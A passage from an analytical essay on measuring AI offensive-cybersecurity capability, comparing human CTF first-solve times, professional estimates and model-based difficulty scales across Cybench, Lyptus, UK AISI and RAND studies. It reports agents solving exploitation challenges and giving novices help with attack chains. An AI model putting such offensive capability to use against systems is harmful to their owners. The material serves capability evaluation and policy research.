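The second event, Cyber Apocalypse, was much larger and harder for the agents. More than 8,100 human teams registered, and 3,994 teams solved at least one of the 62 challenges. CAI solved 20 and placed 859th. Palisade's agent based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had finished one place behind CAI in the first event but solved only five challenges here. Petrov and Volkov attribute this to the fact that about two-thirds of the challenges required a connection to another machine, which their agent was not designed to handle.

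The same limitation would block almost any pwn challenge. Cyber Apocalypse 2024 included pwn, since Cybench's Delulu challenge came from it, and the 2025 event probably did too. But Petrov and Volkov report only totals, so there is no pwn score for AI from either event.

### A clock that starts at first access

To estimate a time horizon from Cyber Apocalypse, Petrov and Volkov needed a human time for each challenge. They used Hack The Box's method, which starts the clock when a participant first downloads the challenge's files or starts its server, and stops it when the participant submits the flag. Hack The Box rates difficulty by the median of these times.

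This clock has two advantages over first-solve time. If a team leaves a challenge until the second day, the wait doesn't count. The median reflects many solvers instead of only the fastest.

However, the clock keeps running while people sleep or work on something else, and a team that downloads every file in the first minute is still effectively timed from the start of the event. Teams that give up have no solve time, so the median for a hard challenge may come from 40 excellent teams, while the median for an easy one includes thousands of beginners. This makes hard challenges look closer in difficulty to easy ones than they are.

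Using only the best teams' times reduces this last problem. Petrov and Volkov treat a team's leaderboard position as a measure of its expertise, and calculate human times from a chosen top share of teams. Using the top 1%, they estimate that AI had a 50% horizon of about an hour. In their abstract, though, they describe this as an hour of effort for a median participant, who is much less skilled than a member of a top-1% team.

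Appendix C of their paper plots the horizon against the share of teams counted as experts and describes the estimates as keeping "a similar order of magnitude", which could still allow them to change several-fold. In the earlier log-normal example, the median team needs 4 hours, while the median team among the fastest 1% needs about 31 minutes, nearly eight times less. The real difference is probably smaller, because a team's leaderboard position reflects its performance across the whole event, not its speed on one challenge. Even so, a horizon of "one hour" means little unless the evaluator specifies which teams' solve times it is based on.

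An hour is also ten times the time horizon that Peters found for the best models of mid-2025. The two figures are based on different ways of timing people and on different agents. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours building the version they entered, while Peters used simple agents with tight limits.

### Fast starts and long stalls

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions between February and June 2025. Five were CTFs:

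| Competition | Claude's place | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| picoCTF, March | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
| AI vs. Humans, March | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
| PlaidCTF, April | Not given | 0 |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | Not given | 0 |
| Airbnb's competition, June | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |

In the other two competitions, teams defended a network against live attackers, so there were no first solves to time. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in one and 6th of 9 in the other. Anthropic entered a similar contest in 2026 with up to 32 agents against teams of eight students, and came 7th of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

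Claude tended to solve challenges quickly or not at all. In Airbnb's competition, it solved 13 challenges within an hour and rose to fourth place, then solved only two more in the next two days. Claude started late in AI vs. Humans but, timed from when it started, kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. Several copies of Claude were working on different challenges at once, so that pace doesn't show how long a single agent spent on each challenge.

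Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd, and first among the AI teams, if it had started on time. Its first place among the AI teams is doubtful, because Petrov and Volkov rank two other agents 20th and 21st.

These results suggest that human difficulty is a better predictor of whether an agent will solve a challenge than of how long the agent will take. In AI vs. Humans, the one challenge that every AI team failed was the one that the fewest human teams solved (about 14%).

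PlaidCTF is the only event for which Anthropic mentions binary exploitation. Claude solved no challenges there, which shows that they were too hard for it but not by how much. About 70% of the teams that entered also solved nothing.

The way people operate an agent also affects its times. During picoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher copied challenge details into a chat window by hand. It did far better with direct access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools.

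Whether CAI appears faster than human teams can depend on when they are compared. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes a competition on industrial control systems in which CAI had 2,900 points after two hours, while the leading human team had 7,300. But CAI was the first to reach 10,000 points, after 5.42 hours. The fastest human team reached that score 9.8 minutes later, and the eventual winner reached it over 100 minutes after CAI.

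*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that CAI also took a first blood in AI vs. Humans, solving a challenge called ThreeKeys four minutes before M53, a human team. A researcher collecting human first-solve times from that event would need to use M53's time instead of CAI's. This correction is easy when AI teams compete under their own names, but impossible when a human team uses an agent without saying so.

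### Hard for people, easy for agents

People and agents struggled with the same challenge in one case from *AI vs. Humans*, but not in some cases from *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. For the second paper, researchers held a 24-hour competition on a university campus, with 17 new challenges in cryptography, reverse engineering, forensics, web security and a mixed category, but no pwn category. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and could use an AI assistant that recorded their conversations.

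The researchers also tested four agent designs on the challenges, each with three Claude models, and gave each of the 12 combinations up to three attempts per challenge. The best combination solved 12 of the 17 challenges in about four hours for less than $100. Its score of 4,900 points was enough for second place among the human teams.

According to the paper, this took about a fifth of the human teams' running time, but the two times were measured differently. The agent's time is the total for all challenges, one after another, with the full time budget counted for each failure. The human teams' time ran from the start of the competition and included meals and sleep, while teammates worked on several challenges at once.

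On a logic challenge, 44% of human teams and about 92% of the agent combinations succeeded. On a cryptography challenge, the rates were 51% for people and 75% for agents.

Other challenges were difficult for agents because of obstacles that would hardly trouble a person. In one reverse engineering challenge, the program had a graphical window, but the best agent's environment had no display, and the agent used up its whole budget trying to run the program. It found the flag after someone told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the program.

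The paper's comparisons of whole categories are less reliable. It gives the same gap of 10.47 percentage points between people and agents for three categories, which looks like a copying error. It also puts agents 55.62 points ahead in the mixed category, which is impossible because agents' success rates there average only 28%.

Seventeen challenges are too few to show how often people and agents disagree about difficulty, and the human results include help from AI. But the agents' failures show that an agent's tools can make an easy challenge look hard. Two of the agent designs solved neither web challenge with any model, largely because they couldn't keep up an exchange with a website. An agent with that limitation would also struggle with a pwn challenge, even one that people solved quickly.

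### First solves on 423 machines

If competitors use AI, first solve times should fall. *The Death of the CTF* (2026) looks for this drop in records of 423 Hack The Box machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. Each machine is a whole system, not a single pwn challenge. For each one, the author collected the time when any player first gained a foothold and the time when any player first gained full control.

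Over the whole period, the time to full control fell by about 16% a year. The release date explains only a small part of the differences between machines (R² = 0.12). The paper also compares machines released before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022:

| Difficulty | Median before | Median after | Change | Machines after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 min | 29 min | −47% | 43 |
| Medium | 1 h 46 min | 1 h 13 min | −32% | 47 |
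| Hard | 4 h 21 min | 3 h 11 min | −27% | 32 |
| Insane | 15 h 27 min | 5 h 3 min | −67% | 15 |

The drops are large, but times were already falling before ChatGPT. The midpoints of the two periods are about 4.3 years apart, and a steady fall of 16.5% a year, the paper's exact figure, would cut times by about 54% over that interval. Times fell by less than this at three of the four difficulty levels. The exception, Insane, has only 15 machines in the later period.

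This is a rough check, because the yearly figure combines all difficulty levels and includes the years after ChatGPT's release. A better test would fit a trend to the 286 earlier machines alone and see whether the later machines fall below it.

*The Death of the CTF* considers other explanations and concludes that AI fits the data best, although it does not claim to prove causation. It argues in part that more players would speed up solves about equally at all difficulty levels, and that the observed drops in solve time instead increase with difficulty. The drops actually shrink from Easy to Hard and are larger only for Insane.

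Growth in the number of players wouldn't necessarily shorten first solve times equally on all machines. In the log-normal model, going from 100 teams to 1,000 cuts the fastest team's time by 25% if solving times vary little (a log standard deviation of 0.4) and by 59% if they vary a lot (1.2). If solving times vary most on the hardest machines, growth would reduce first solve times there by the largest percentage.

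The paper also argues that published solutions should mainly help players gain a foothold, but that the time from foothold to full control fell by a larger percentage at most levels. On Hard machines, the median time to a foothold didn't fall. This is the paper's best evidence against published solutions as the main cause, but not decisive, since such solutions usually explain both steps. The paper also suggests that times fell more on Windows machines because attacks on them are better documented, though good documentation helps people as well as models.

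AI probably contributed to the fall, but these data can't show how much. They also end in October 2025, just before the release of the models that players describe as the turning point.

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition in November 2025 provides a more direct comparison. Among the strongest teams, those that used AI completed challenges three to four times as fast as human-only teams. That is 1.6 to 2 doublings, or about a fifth of Cybench's range. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so some of the difference may come from the teams themselves.

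Although AI-assisted teams were faster, the best of them solved 32 of the 36 challenges, while the best human-only team solved all 36. Hack The Box said in a March 2026 press release that AI improved teams' solve rates most on medium challenges, and that the hardest ones still needed human judgement. AI use therefore shortens some first solve times much more than others, so scaling them all by a factor of three or four would not recover human solve times.

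### Competitors' accounts from 2026

Players describe a sudden change in late 2025 and early 2026. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former member of a leading international team, says that GPT-4 could already solve many medium challenges but few hard ones. It says that with Claude Opus 4.5, agents could solve almost all medium challenges and some hard ones, and that GPT-5.5 can solve pwn challenges in Hack The Box's top difficulty class from a single prompt.

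*CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by the security company Include Security, describes the same change at BSidesSF, a San Francisco competition with easy to medium challenges. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving everything, although almost half the players in the room seemed to have ChatGPT open. In 2026, 16 teams solved every challenge.

The leading teams had programs that watched for new challenges, started several agents on each one, and submitted the flags automatically. Most challenges were solved within minutes of release. The agents also solved difficult pwn challenges that the author thinks nobody would have solved the year before. A first solve time from this event mostly measures how fast the best automated system ran.

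Hack The Box reports a similar jump at its annual competition for company teams, where the number of teams that solved every challenge rose from 2 in 2024 to 3 in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The median solve time, by contrast, changed most in the first year, falling by 586 minutes from 2024 to 2025 and by another 151 from 2025 to 2026. Hack The Box cautions that the number and mix of challenges changed from year to year.

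RITSEC CTF, a university competition with about 800 teams, banned AI, but its solve times still weren't all human. *ritsec 2026* (2026), by the person in charge of the competition's challenges, reports that organisers disqualified more than 100 teams for using AI. Thirty-six of the top 50 teams in CTFtime's world ranking took part, and only eight of them avoided disqualification. The organisers focused their checks on the top of the scoreboard, so they probably missed other violations.

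The organisers used solve time to find suspects. The author had designed some challenges to take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but an AI model almost no time, and many teams solved them within ten minutes. A fast solve prompted the organisers to ask how the team had found the answer, but wasn't enough for disqualification. Most disqualifications came from players submitting flags that a model had made up.

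The hacking conference DEF CON allowed AI in its 2026 qualifier as long as people led the work. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) was written by members of a joint Brazilian team that declared its approach as "HumanLedAi" and came 28th of 686. One of the team's solves shows how hard it can be to separate human time from machine time. The challenge consisted of photographs of printed network data, part of which was missing. People typed in the data, and one of them realised that a checksum limited what the missing part could be. An agent then worked out a missing timestamp that the calculation needed.

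People still did better than AI in the hardest competitions. Include Security reports that AI could not solve most challenges at DEF CON on its own, and that it gave players major help on only two of them in August 2025. 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that an AI entrant came 18th in the general division at the July 2026 finals of Codegate, a South Korean competition.

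### The years that still give human times

The value of a first solve time as a human measure depends on when the competition took place.

| Period | AI available to competitors | Value as a human time |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | Little of use | Good |
| November 2022 to 2024 | Chatbots that solved some easy and medium challenges | Usually good for hard challenges, less certain for easy ones |
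| 2025 | Chatbots in wide use, with some competitive agents | Doubtful unless AI use is known |
| 2026 | Agents that solve most easy and medium challenges | Poor, except at AI-free events |

Only six of Cybench's 40 tasks predate ChatGPT. Its two pwn tasks came later, in August 2023 and March 2024, but humans probably set their first-solve times. None of the eight models in the first Cybench tests could solve either task, and some of those models were newer than any the competitors had.

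Human times from older competitions are more trustworthy, but models may have learned the published solutions. A model is less likely to have seen the solution to a challenge from 2026, but an agent may have solved the challenge first. A good test therefore needs new challenges that people have solved without AI.

### AI-free events and declared AI use

Organisers can supervise players most easily in person. The final of LakeCTF, run by a student team at the Swiss university EPFL, banned AI and gave 80 people in ten teams about 20 challenges over eight hours, according to EPFL. Online, the ban depends on trust. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* says the organisers will not enforce the ban, because people who play on their own computers can always run a model. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, suggests live contests without AI in which players share their screens.

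Times from such finals would not be directly comparable with those on the old scale, because the fastest of ten teams usually takes much longer than the fastest of 1,000. An eight-hour limit also leaves the longest challenges without a time. Organisers could reduce the effect of having fewer teams by recording when every team opened and solved each challenge, then publishing the median time as well as the fastest.

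The choice of challenges also affects how people and AI compare. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026) describes an on-site final in which 50 people had six hours for five challenges that the organisers had designed to resist language models. The human times may be sound, but an AI model would look weaker on these challenges than on ordinary ones.

Asking teams to declare their AI use would take less work and could cover far more challenges. UMassCTF (2026) created an "Old Fashioned" division for teams that don't use autonomous agents. KalmarCTF added a humans-only scoreboard without prizes, which *ritsec 2026* says gave teams no real incentive to lie. CyLab Academy reports that platforms have also begun to let organisers allow or restrict AI.

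*The Death of the CTF* proposes a "Solved with AI" switch that players would set each time they submit a flag. This would be more useful than one declaration per team, because a team may use an agent for one challenge and work on the next by hand. Researchers could then calculate separate times for people and for AI-assisted teams on the same new challenges, including pwn.

False declarations would affect first-solve times more than medians. If the fastest team hides its use of AI, its time is wrongly recorded as the human first-solve time for that challenge. The median time of 50 teams would barely change if one of them did this.

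## First solve times checked against timed experts and statistical models

An evaluator can check whether first solve times also track ordinary expert effort by asking professionals how long the same tasks take. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, did something close to this in 2026.

### Professional times for Cybench tasks

According to Clark in *Import AI 452*, Lyptus assembled 291 offensive security tasks from seven benchmarks, including Cybench, and had ten professionals calibrate the time estimates. Five of these are the benchmarks from Peters's first study. The other two, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, use flaws from real software, and *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) had named both as planned additions. The Lyptus study is therefore probably the extension that Peters and Payne announced.

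A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, lists the range of human times in each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Shortest task | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 5 s | 5.6 min |
| NL2Bash | 9.5 s | 18 min |
| InterCode-CTF | 4.5 min | 41 min |
| NYU CTF Bench | 35 min | 6.8 h |
| Cybench | 37 min | 6.3 h |
| CVE-Bench | 2.4 h | 4.6 h |
| CyberGym | 2.8 h | 6.5 h |

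The professional times cover a far narrower range than Cybench's first solve times, which run from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The shortest professional time is 19 times as long as the shortest first solve, and the longest is a quarter of the longest first solve. The professional times span 3.3 doublings, compared with 9.5 for the first solve times. The summary doesn't give the number of Cybench tasks, though, and if Lyptus left out some of the easiest or hardest ones, that alone would narrow the range.

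If the tasks are the same, there are good reasons for the shortest time to rise and the longest to fall. In the log-normal example, the median team takes 13 times as long as the first solver, which would turn 2 minutes into 26. A professional also needs a few minutes to read an unfamiliar file and set up tools, even for an easy task.

The longest times are lower in the professionals' figures because first solve times can include hours when nobody was working on the task. Robust CBC has the longest first solve time. If it is in Lyptus's set, the professionals put it at 6.3 hours or less, which would support the suspicion that teams left it until the second day. But people also tend to avoid extreme answers when estimating times, and anyone who has read the solution may underestimate how long it takes to find.

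The two scales may also not be independent. Peters planned to reconcile the professionals' estimates with first-blood data where it existed. If Lyptus did this for Cybench, it moved the estimates closer to the first solve times, and the professionals' original estimates may have differed from those times even more.

A narrower range of professional times would also change measured growth rates, because no fixed multiple of first solve time can lengthen the shortest task while shortening the longest. The limit for models rose almost sevenfold in first solve time, from 11 minutes in the first Cybench test to 75 minutes in the US institute's tests a few months later. Suppose the same tasks are shortest and longest on both scales, and the rest lie on a straight line between them on logarithmic axes. The limit in professional time would then have risen only about twofold, from about 68 to 133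 minutes.

The NYU tasks also look longer on the professional scale. Zhang and colleagues matched a top NYU rating to a Cybench task with a first solve time of 45 minutes. The longest NYU task in Lyptus's set takes 6.8 hours, nine times as long. Zhang and colleagues may have had a different NYU task in mind, but the difference is in the expected direction.

### Lyptus's horizons

With 2 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a starting horizon of 30 seconds, for GPT-2 in 2019. The horizon therefore doubled between eight and nine times in seven years, or once every 9.8 months. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024, and the two newest models were above both trend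 lines.

These horizons are about 30 times the six minutes that Peters found in mid-2025. Peters's trend would have reached only about 18 minutes by February 2026. The remaining tenfold difference could come from unusually good new models, larger budgets (Peters allowed 25 tool calls), or the new human times. These causes can't be separated using the headline figures alone, so the two studies together don't establish a thirtyfold gain in ability within a year.

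When Lyptus reran GPT-5.3 Codex on the tasks it had failed, with a budget of 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, the horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That gain equals about ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months. Part of it may be luck, because the model got a second attempt at the tasks it had failed but did not have to repeat the ones it had solved. The new figure is also an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes 6.8 hours and the estimate assumes that the fitted curve keeps its shape beyond that point.

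### The UK institute's horizons

In its May 2026 analysis, the UK AI Security Institute uses a stricter definition of a model's horizon, which is the human task time at which the model's success rate is 80%, using a simple agent and 2.5 million tokens per task. By this definition, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons doubled every 8 months, which is about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

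Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that the suite could no longer measure them. The suite's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

AISI keeps the token limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. But failures caused by the limit reflect how efficiently a model uses tokens as much as whether it could solve the task. They also occur mainly on the longest tasks, where a strong model's horizon lies.

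| Study | Source of human times | Success level | Limit per task | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | First solves, some timings, AI-assisted estimates | 50% | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTF tasks | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 50% | 2 million tokens | 5.7 months, models since 2024 |
| AISI, May 2026 | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months, since late 2024 |

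The doubling times are much closer than the horizons are. Some agreement is expected because the studies tested many of the same models and two share five benchmarks. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks, at 80% success over the same period, and METR's human times come from software engineers. This is more independent evidence of a rapid trend, but it doesn't show which horizon estimate is right.

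In a later comparison of open and closed models, UK AISI graded 70 narrow cyber tasks by skill level instead of by time. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. This lag between release dates can be measured without human solve times, so it is useful when the longest tasks lack reliable ones.

### Whose time, and how it is obtained

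Human solve time also depends on who attempts the task. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants were novices and people with technical backgrounds, and half of them could use AI chatbots. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete attack.

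Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Participants had eight hours, so their solve times for those chains are known only to exceed eight hours. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant.

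Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. In one case, a model used progress that another model had left on the target.

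These agents completed tasks that would take RAND's participants more than eight hours, while Opus 4.6 has an even chance of completing a task that would take Lyptus's professionals 3.2 hours. The tasks differ, so the two figures don't give a conversion rate between novices and professionals. But they show that "an eight-hour task" is meaningless without specifying who would need eight hours. Cybench's first solve times are at the other extreme from RAND's, because they come from the best specialists in a large field.

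Timing people also has a selection problem, because someone who gives up produces no completion time. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), about four engineers attempt each of METR's software tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two engineers succeed after one hour and four hours, and the other two give up after eight, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, too few attempts succeeded or the timings were otherwise unusable, so METR used an expert's value instead.

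An estimate can cover a task that nobody finished, costs far less, and doesn't leave out the people who gave up, but it isn't checked against anything. The longest tasks have the fewest successful attempts, so evaluators rely most on estimates for those tasks. A first solve time at least shows that somebody solved the task, and by when.

### Difficulty inferred from model results

Even a perfectly measured human time is useful only if it predicts how difficult the task is for models. One way to test this is to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures alone, then compare those estimates with the human times.

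Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, do this with item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and questions' difficulties from the same answers. The chance that a model solves a task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The curve has the same S shape as the one for time horizons. The difference is that b comes from the pattern of results across many models, whereas a horizon curve uses the logarithm of human time in its place.

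Difficulty (b) on this scale has no unit, so Liu and colleagues calibrated it against human times for METR's 170 software tasks. A linear fit between b and the logarithm of human time had an R² of 0.81, and each one-point increase in b corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They used this fit to predict human times for other benchmarks from model results alone.

On Cybench, the predictions had a modest R² of 0.45 against first solve times, yet 92.3% of them were within a factor of two. Both results are possible because R² measures error relative to the spread of the times being predicted. Suppose every task in a set had a first solve time between 5 and 20 minutes. Predicting 10 minutes for all of them would be within a factor of two every time, but R² would be no higher than zero because the prediction would explain none of the differences between tasks.

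The tasks behind these figures probably covered a narrow range of first solve times. Liu and colleagues kept only the Cybench tasks that at least one model solved, and they limited agents to 15 iterations, as in the first Cybench test. If prediction errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the two figures imply that the middle 95% of first solve times in the set span a factor of about eight at most, while the whole benchmark spans a factor of 747. Alternatively, most predictions may have been close and one or two very far off. Such misses would barely change the share within the band but could lower R² a great deal. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a share of 92.3% is possible only with 13, 26 or 39 tasks, of which one, two or three, respectively, were outside the band.

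Leaving out tasks that no model solved makes statistical sense, since failure by every model shows only that the task is too hard for all of them. But it also removes the worst possible disagreements between first solve time and model results. For example, the comparison would omit a task that a human team solved in 20 minutes and no model ever solved, even though such a task would be strong evidence against using first solve time to measure difficulty for AI.

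Each difficulty estimate also rests on little evidence. Only nine of the models Liu and colleagues list have Cybench results, and only one of those, GPT-4o, also has results on the METR tasks that set the scale. The two benchmarks are otherwise linked through models that have other tests in common. Randomly deleting half of all the results barely changed the difficulty estimates (a rank correlation of 0.97), but that test covered all the benchmarks together, so it is weak evidence that the estimates for a few dozen CTF tasks are stable.

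It is also puzzling that the predictions match first solve times. METR's times describe an engineer with relevant knowledge, so a scale anchored to them should predict a typical expert's time. If the fastest team were 13 times as fast as a typical expert, the predictions for Cybench should have been much too long, but they weren't. Perhaps CTF tasks are easier for models, compared with people, than software tasks are, and this cancels out the fastest team's speed advantage.

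Liu and colleagues also asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate how long an expert would take. Both put the tasks in roughly the right order but gave times consistently longer than the first solve times, which Liu and colleagues count as overestimation. The models may not be wrong, since Lyptus's professionals also gave much longer times for the shortest tasks. *BRIDGE* moderately supports using first solve time to rank tasks, but its agreement with first solve times in minutes is little evidence of how long an expert would need.

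### A flat stretch on software tasks

Horizon curves and *BRIDGE* both assume that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 software tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the assumed straight line with a curve that could bend but never fall. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to straight elsewhere.

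On average, then, a 30-minute software task is barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one. So raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The flexible curve also predicted results on held-out task families better on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of this improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4.

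Where success rates fall slowly with task length, a small improvement in a model can greatly increase its 50% horizon. Suppose one model has a 50% chance on 2-minute tasks and a 38% chance on 11-minute tasks, and a slightly better model has chances of 62% and 50%. The success rate rises by only 12 percentage points at each length, but the horizon rises more than fivefold, from 2 minutes to 11. Clark describes an extreme case from a study of 3,000 text-based work tasks, where success declined very slowly with task length and the 50% horizon went from a few hours to a week in little more than a year.

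The first Cybench results also showed a sharp drop in model success, at a first solve time of 11 minutes, and the two findings may be connected. Evaluators would see such a drop if difficulty for models was roughly flat from 2 to 11 minutes and then rose steeply. A model good enough to solve one task in the flat range would be nearly good enough to solve them all, but it would fail on the harder tasks beyond 11 minutes. The 11-minute limit would then mark where difficulty starts to rise steeply. It would be a poor measure of the models' ability, because models with a range of abilities would reach the same limit.

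The limit's rise from 11 minutes to 75 within months could also overstate how much models improved. If there was a second flat stretch between 20 and 75 minutes, a modest improvement could have carried models across it. o1's results in that range somewhat fit this explanation, since its successes had no clear relation to first-solve time. But the range holds only 13 tasks, far too few to establish a flat stretch, and changes to the agents between the tests may explain the rise just as well.

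This is an inference about what a flat stretch would do, because Nguyen and Fithian analysed only software tasks. Their flat stretch is also measured in engineers' working time, not first-solve time. If Lyptus's professional times are right, every Cybench task in its set takes more than 37 minutes of working time, which is above the flat stretch. The 11-minute cliff therefore can't simply be METR's flat stretch. Cybench would need a flat stretch of its own, and finding it would require more tasks with short and medium times.

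### What a falling curve can't reveal

Some researchers have used horizon curves to study how agents fail during a task. The idea comes from survival analysis, which studies how long patients live or machines run. If an agent had a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each minute of human work, and it completed half of all one-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. Success rates on METR's tasks fall more slowly than this, and several analysts concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as it gets further into a task.

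*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the curve can flatten even when the risk never changes within any task. Suppose the agent's chance of survival halves every 15 minutes on half of all tasks and every 4 hours on the rest. The agent then completes 45% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, it would complete 20% of two-hour tasks, but it actually completes 36%, because its successes are mostly on the safer kind of task.

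Repeated runs of a model on the same task show how much its success depends on the task rather than on luck. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its attempts at one-hour tasks. It might have a 50% chance on every task, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others. Its average success rate is the same in both cases, but if it attempts each task twice, it succeeds both times on 25% of tasks in the first case and on 50% in the second. METR's data are closer to the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a model on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, where independent luck would have given about 60%. Much of what makes a task hard for a model is therefore unrelated to how long people need for it.

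Even repeated runs can't show when in a task an agent fails unless the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which a 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B, an open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. The drop was larger for gpt-oss-20b, which was tested on tasks twice as long. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b.

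These were arithmetic puzzles, and nobody has run the same test on CTF tasks. But a pwn challenge that takes people ten hours usually has more code to read from the start than one that takes them an hour, so an agent may go wrong early in the long challenge on a step it would have managed in the short one. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still on course at fixed checkpoints. Cybench's subtasks resemble checkpoints, but they also guide the model, so results with them don't show how far it would have got without them.

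The survival reading is even less safe with first solve times, because it needs times that measure work. A first solve time that includes a night's sleep can't support a claim about risk per minute. The curve fitted to o1's Cybench results has a steepness of about 1.9, and in Zhao's model any value above one implies that the risk of failure rises during a task. But the steepness depends on which times are used. Under the straight-line conversion to Lyptus's professional times, the same results would give a steepness of more than 5.

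Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data also shows that timed and estimated tasks don't always lead to the same conclusion. Assuming the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, repeated runs on all tasks pointed to a rising risk for nine of the ten leading models in the newer dataset. The result was clear for none of the ten when only timed tasks were used, and for none of six when only estimated tasks were used. Smaller sets of tasks make any result less certain, but the central estimates across all the models also shifted. Zhao gives errors in the human times and differences between the two sets of tasks as possible reasons, but doesn't settle on either. Evaluators who mix the two kinds of time, as AISI does, should publish separate results for each.

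### Human time or model difficulty as the axis

Given these problems, evaluators could drop human time and plot models against difficulty inferred from model results. They would no longer have to pay experts or reconstruct chat messages from 2022, and the new axis would by design predict other models' results. It would also account for challenges whose difficulty differs between people and agents, such as the reverse engineering challenge at the campus competition that an agent failed because its environment had no display.

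That last advantage is also a weakness, because tasks rate as harder on a model-based scale when the agent lacks a display, refuses to help with hacking or is limited to 15 steps, and as easier when a published solution is in the training data. If evaluators fix the agent, the measured difficulty changes and earlier scores lose their meaning. Human solve times don't change when the agent does, which is why the change in Cybench results between August and December 2024 was so easy to see.

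Model results also can't give a reliable difficulty for tasks that every model fails, which Liu and colleagues excluded, or for tasks that every model solves. By 2026 the best models solved nearly all of Cybench. Evaluators most want to know the difficulty of new tasks that current models can't solve, and only people can supply it in advance. Model rankings can also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues place Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI, using a similar method on other tests, ranked Gemini 3 Pro higher.

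Peters defends horizons by arguing that a policymaker can understand what a six-minute task is, whereas a difficulty of 1.4 on a unitless scale means nothing to anyone outside the field. But a time in minutes can mislead when it is the fastest team's time.

For broad trends, the choice may matter less than it seems. Nguyen and Fithian used their flexible curve to calculate each model's ability from its results, then rescaled the abilities to fit METR's chart. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), more closely than the horizons from the improved curve did. METR's chart can therefore be read as a chart of ability with its axis labelled in minutes. The overall rise would still appear on a different axis, but a statement such as "this model handles 10-minute tasks" might not hold.

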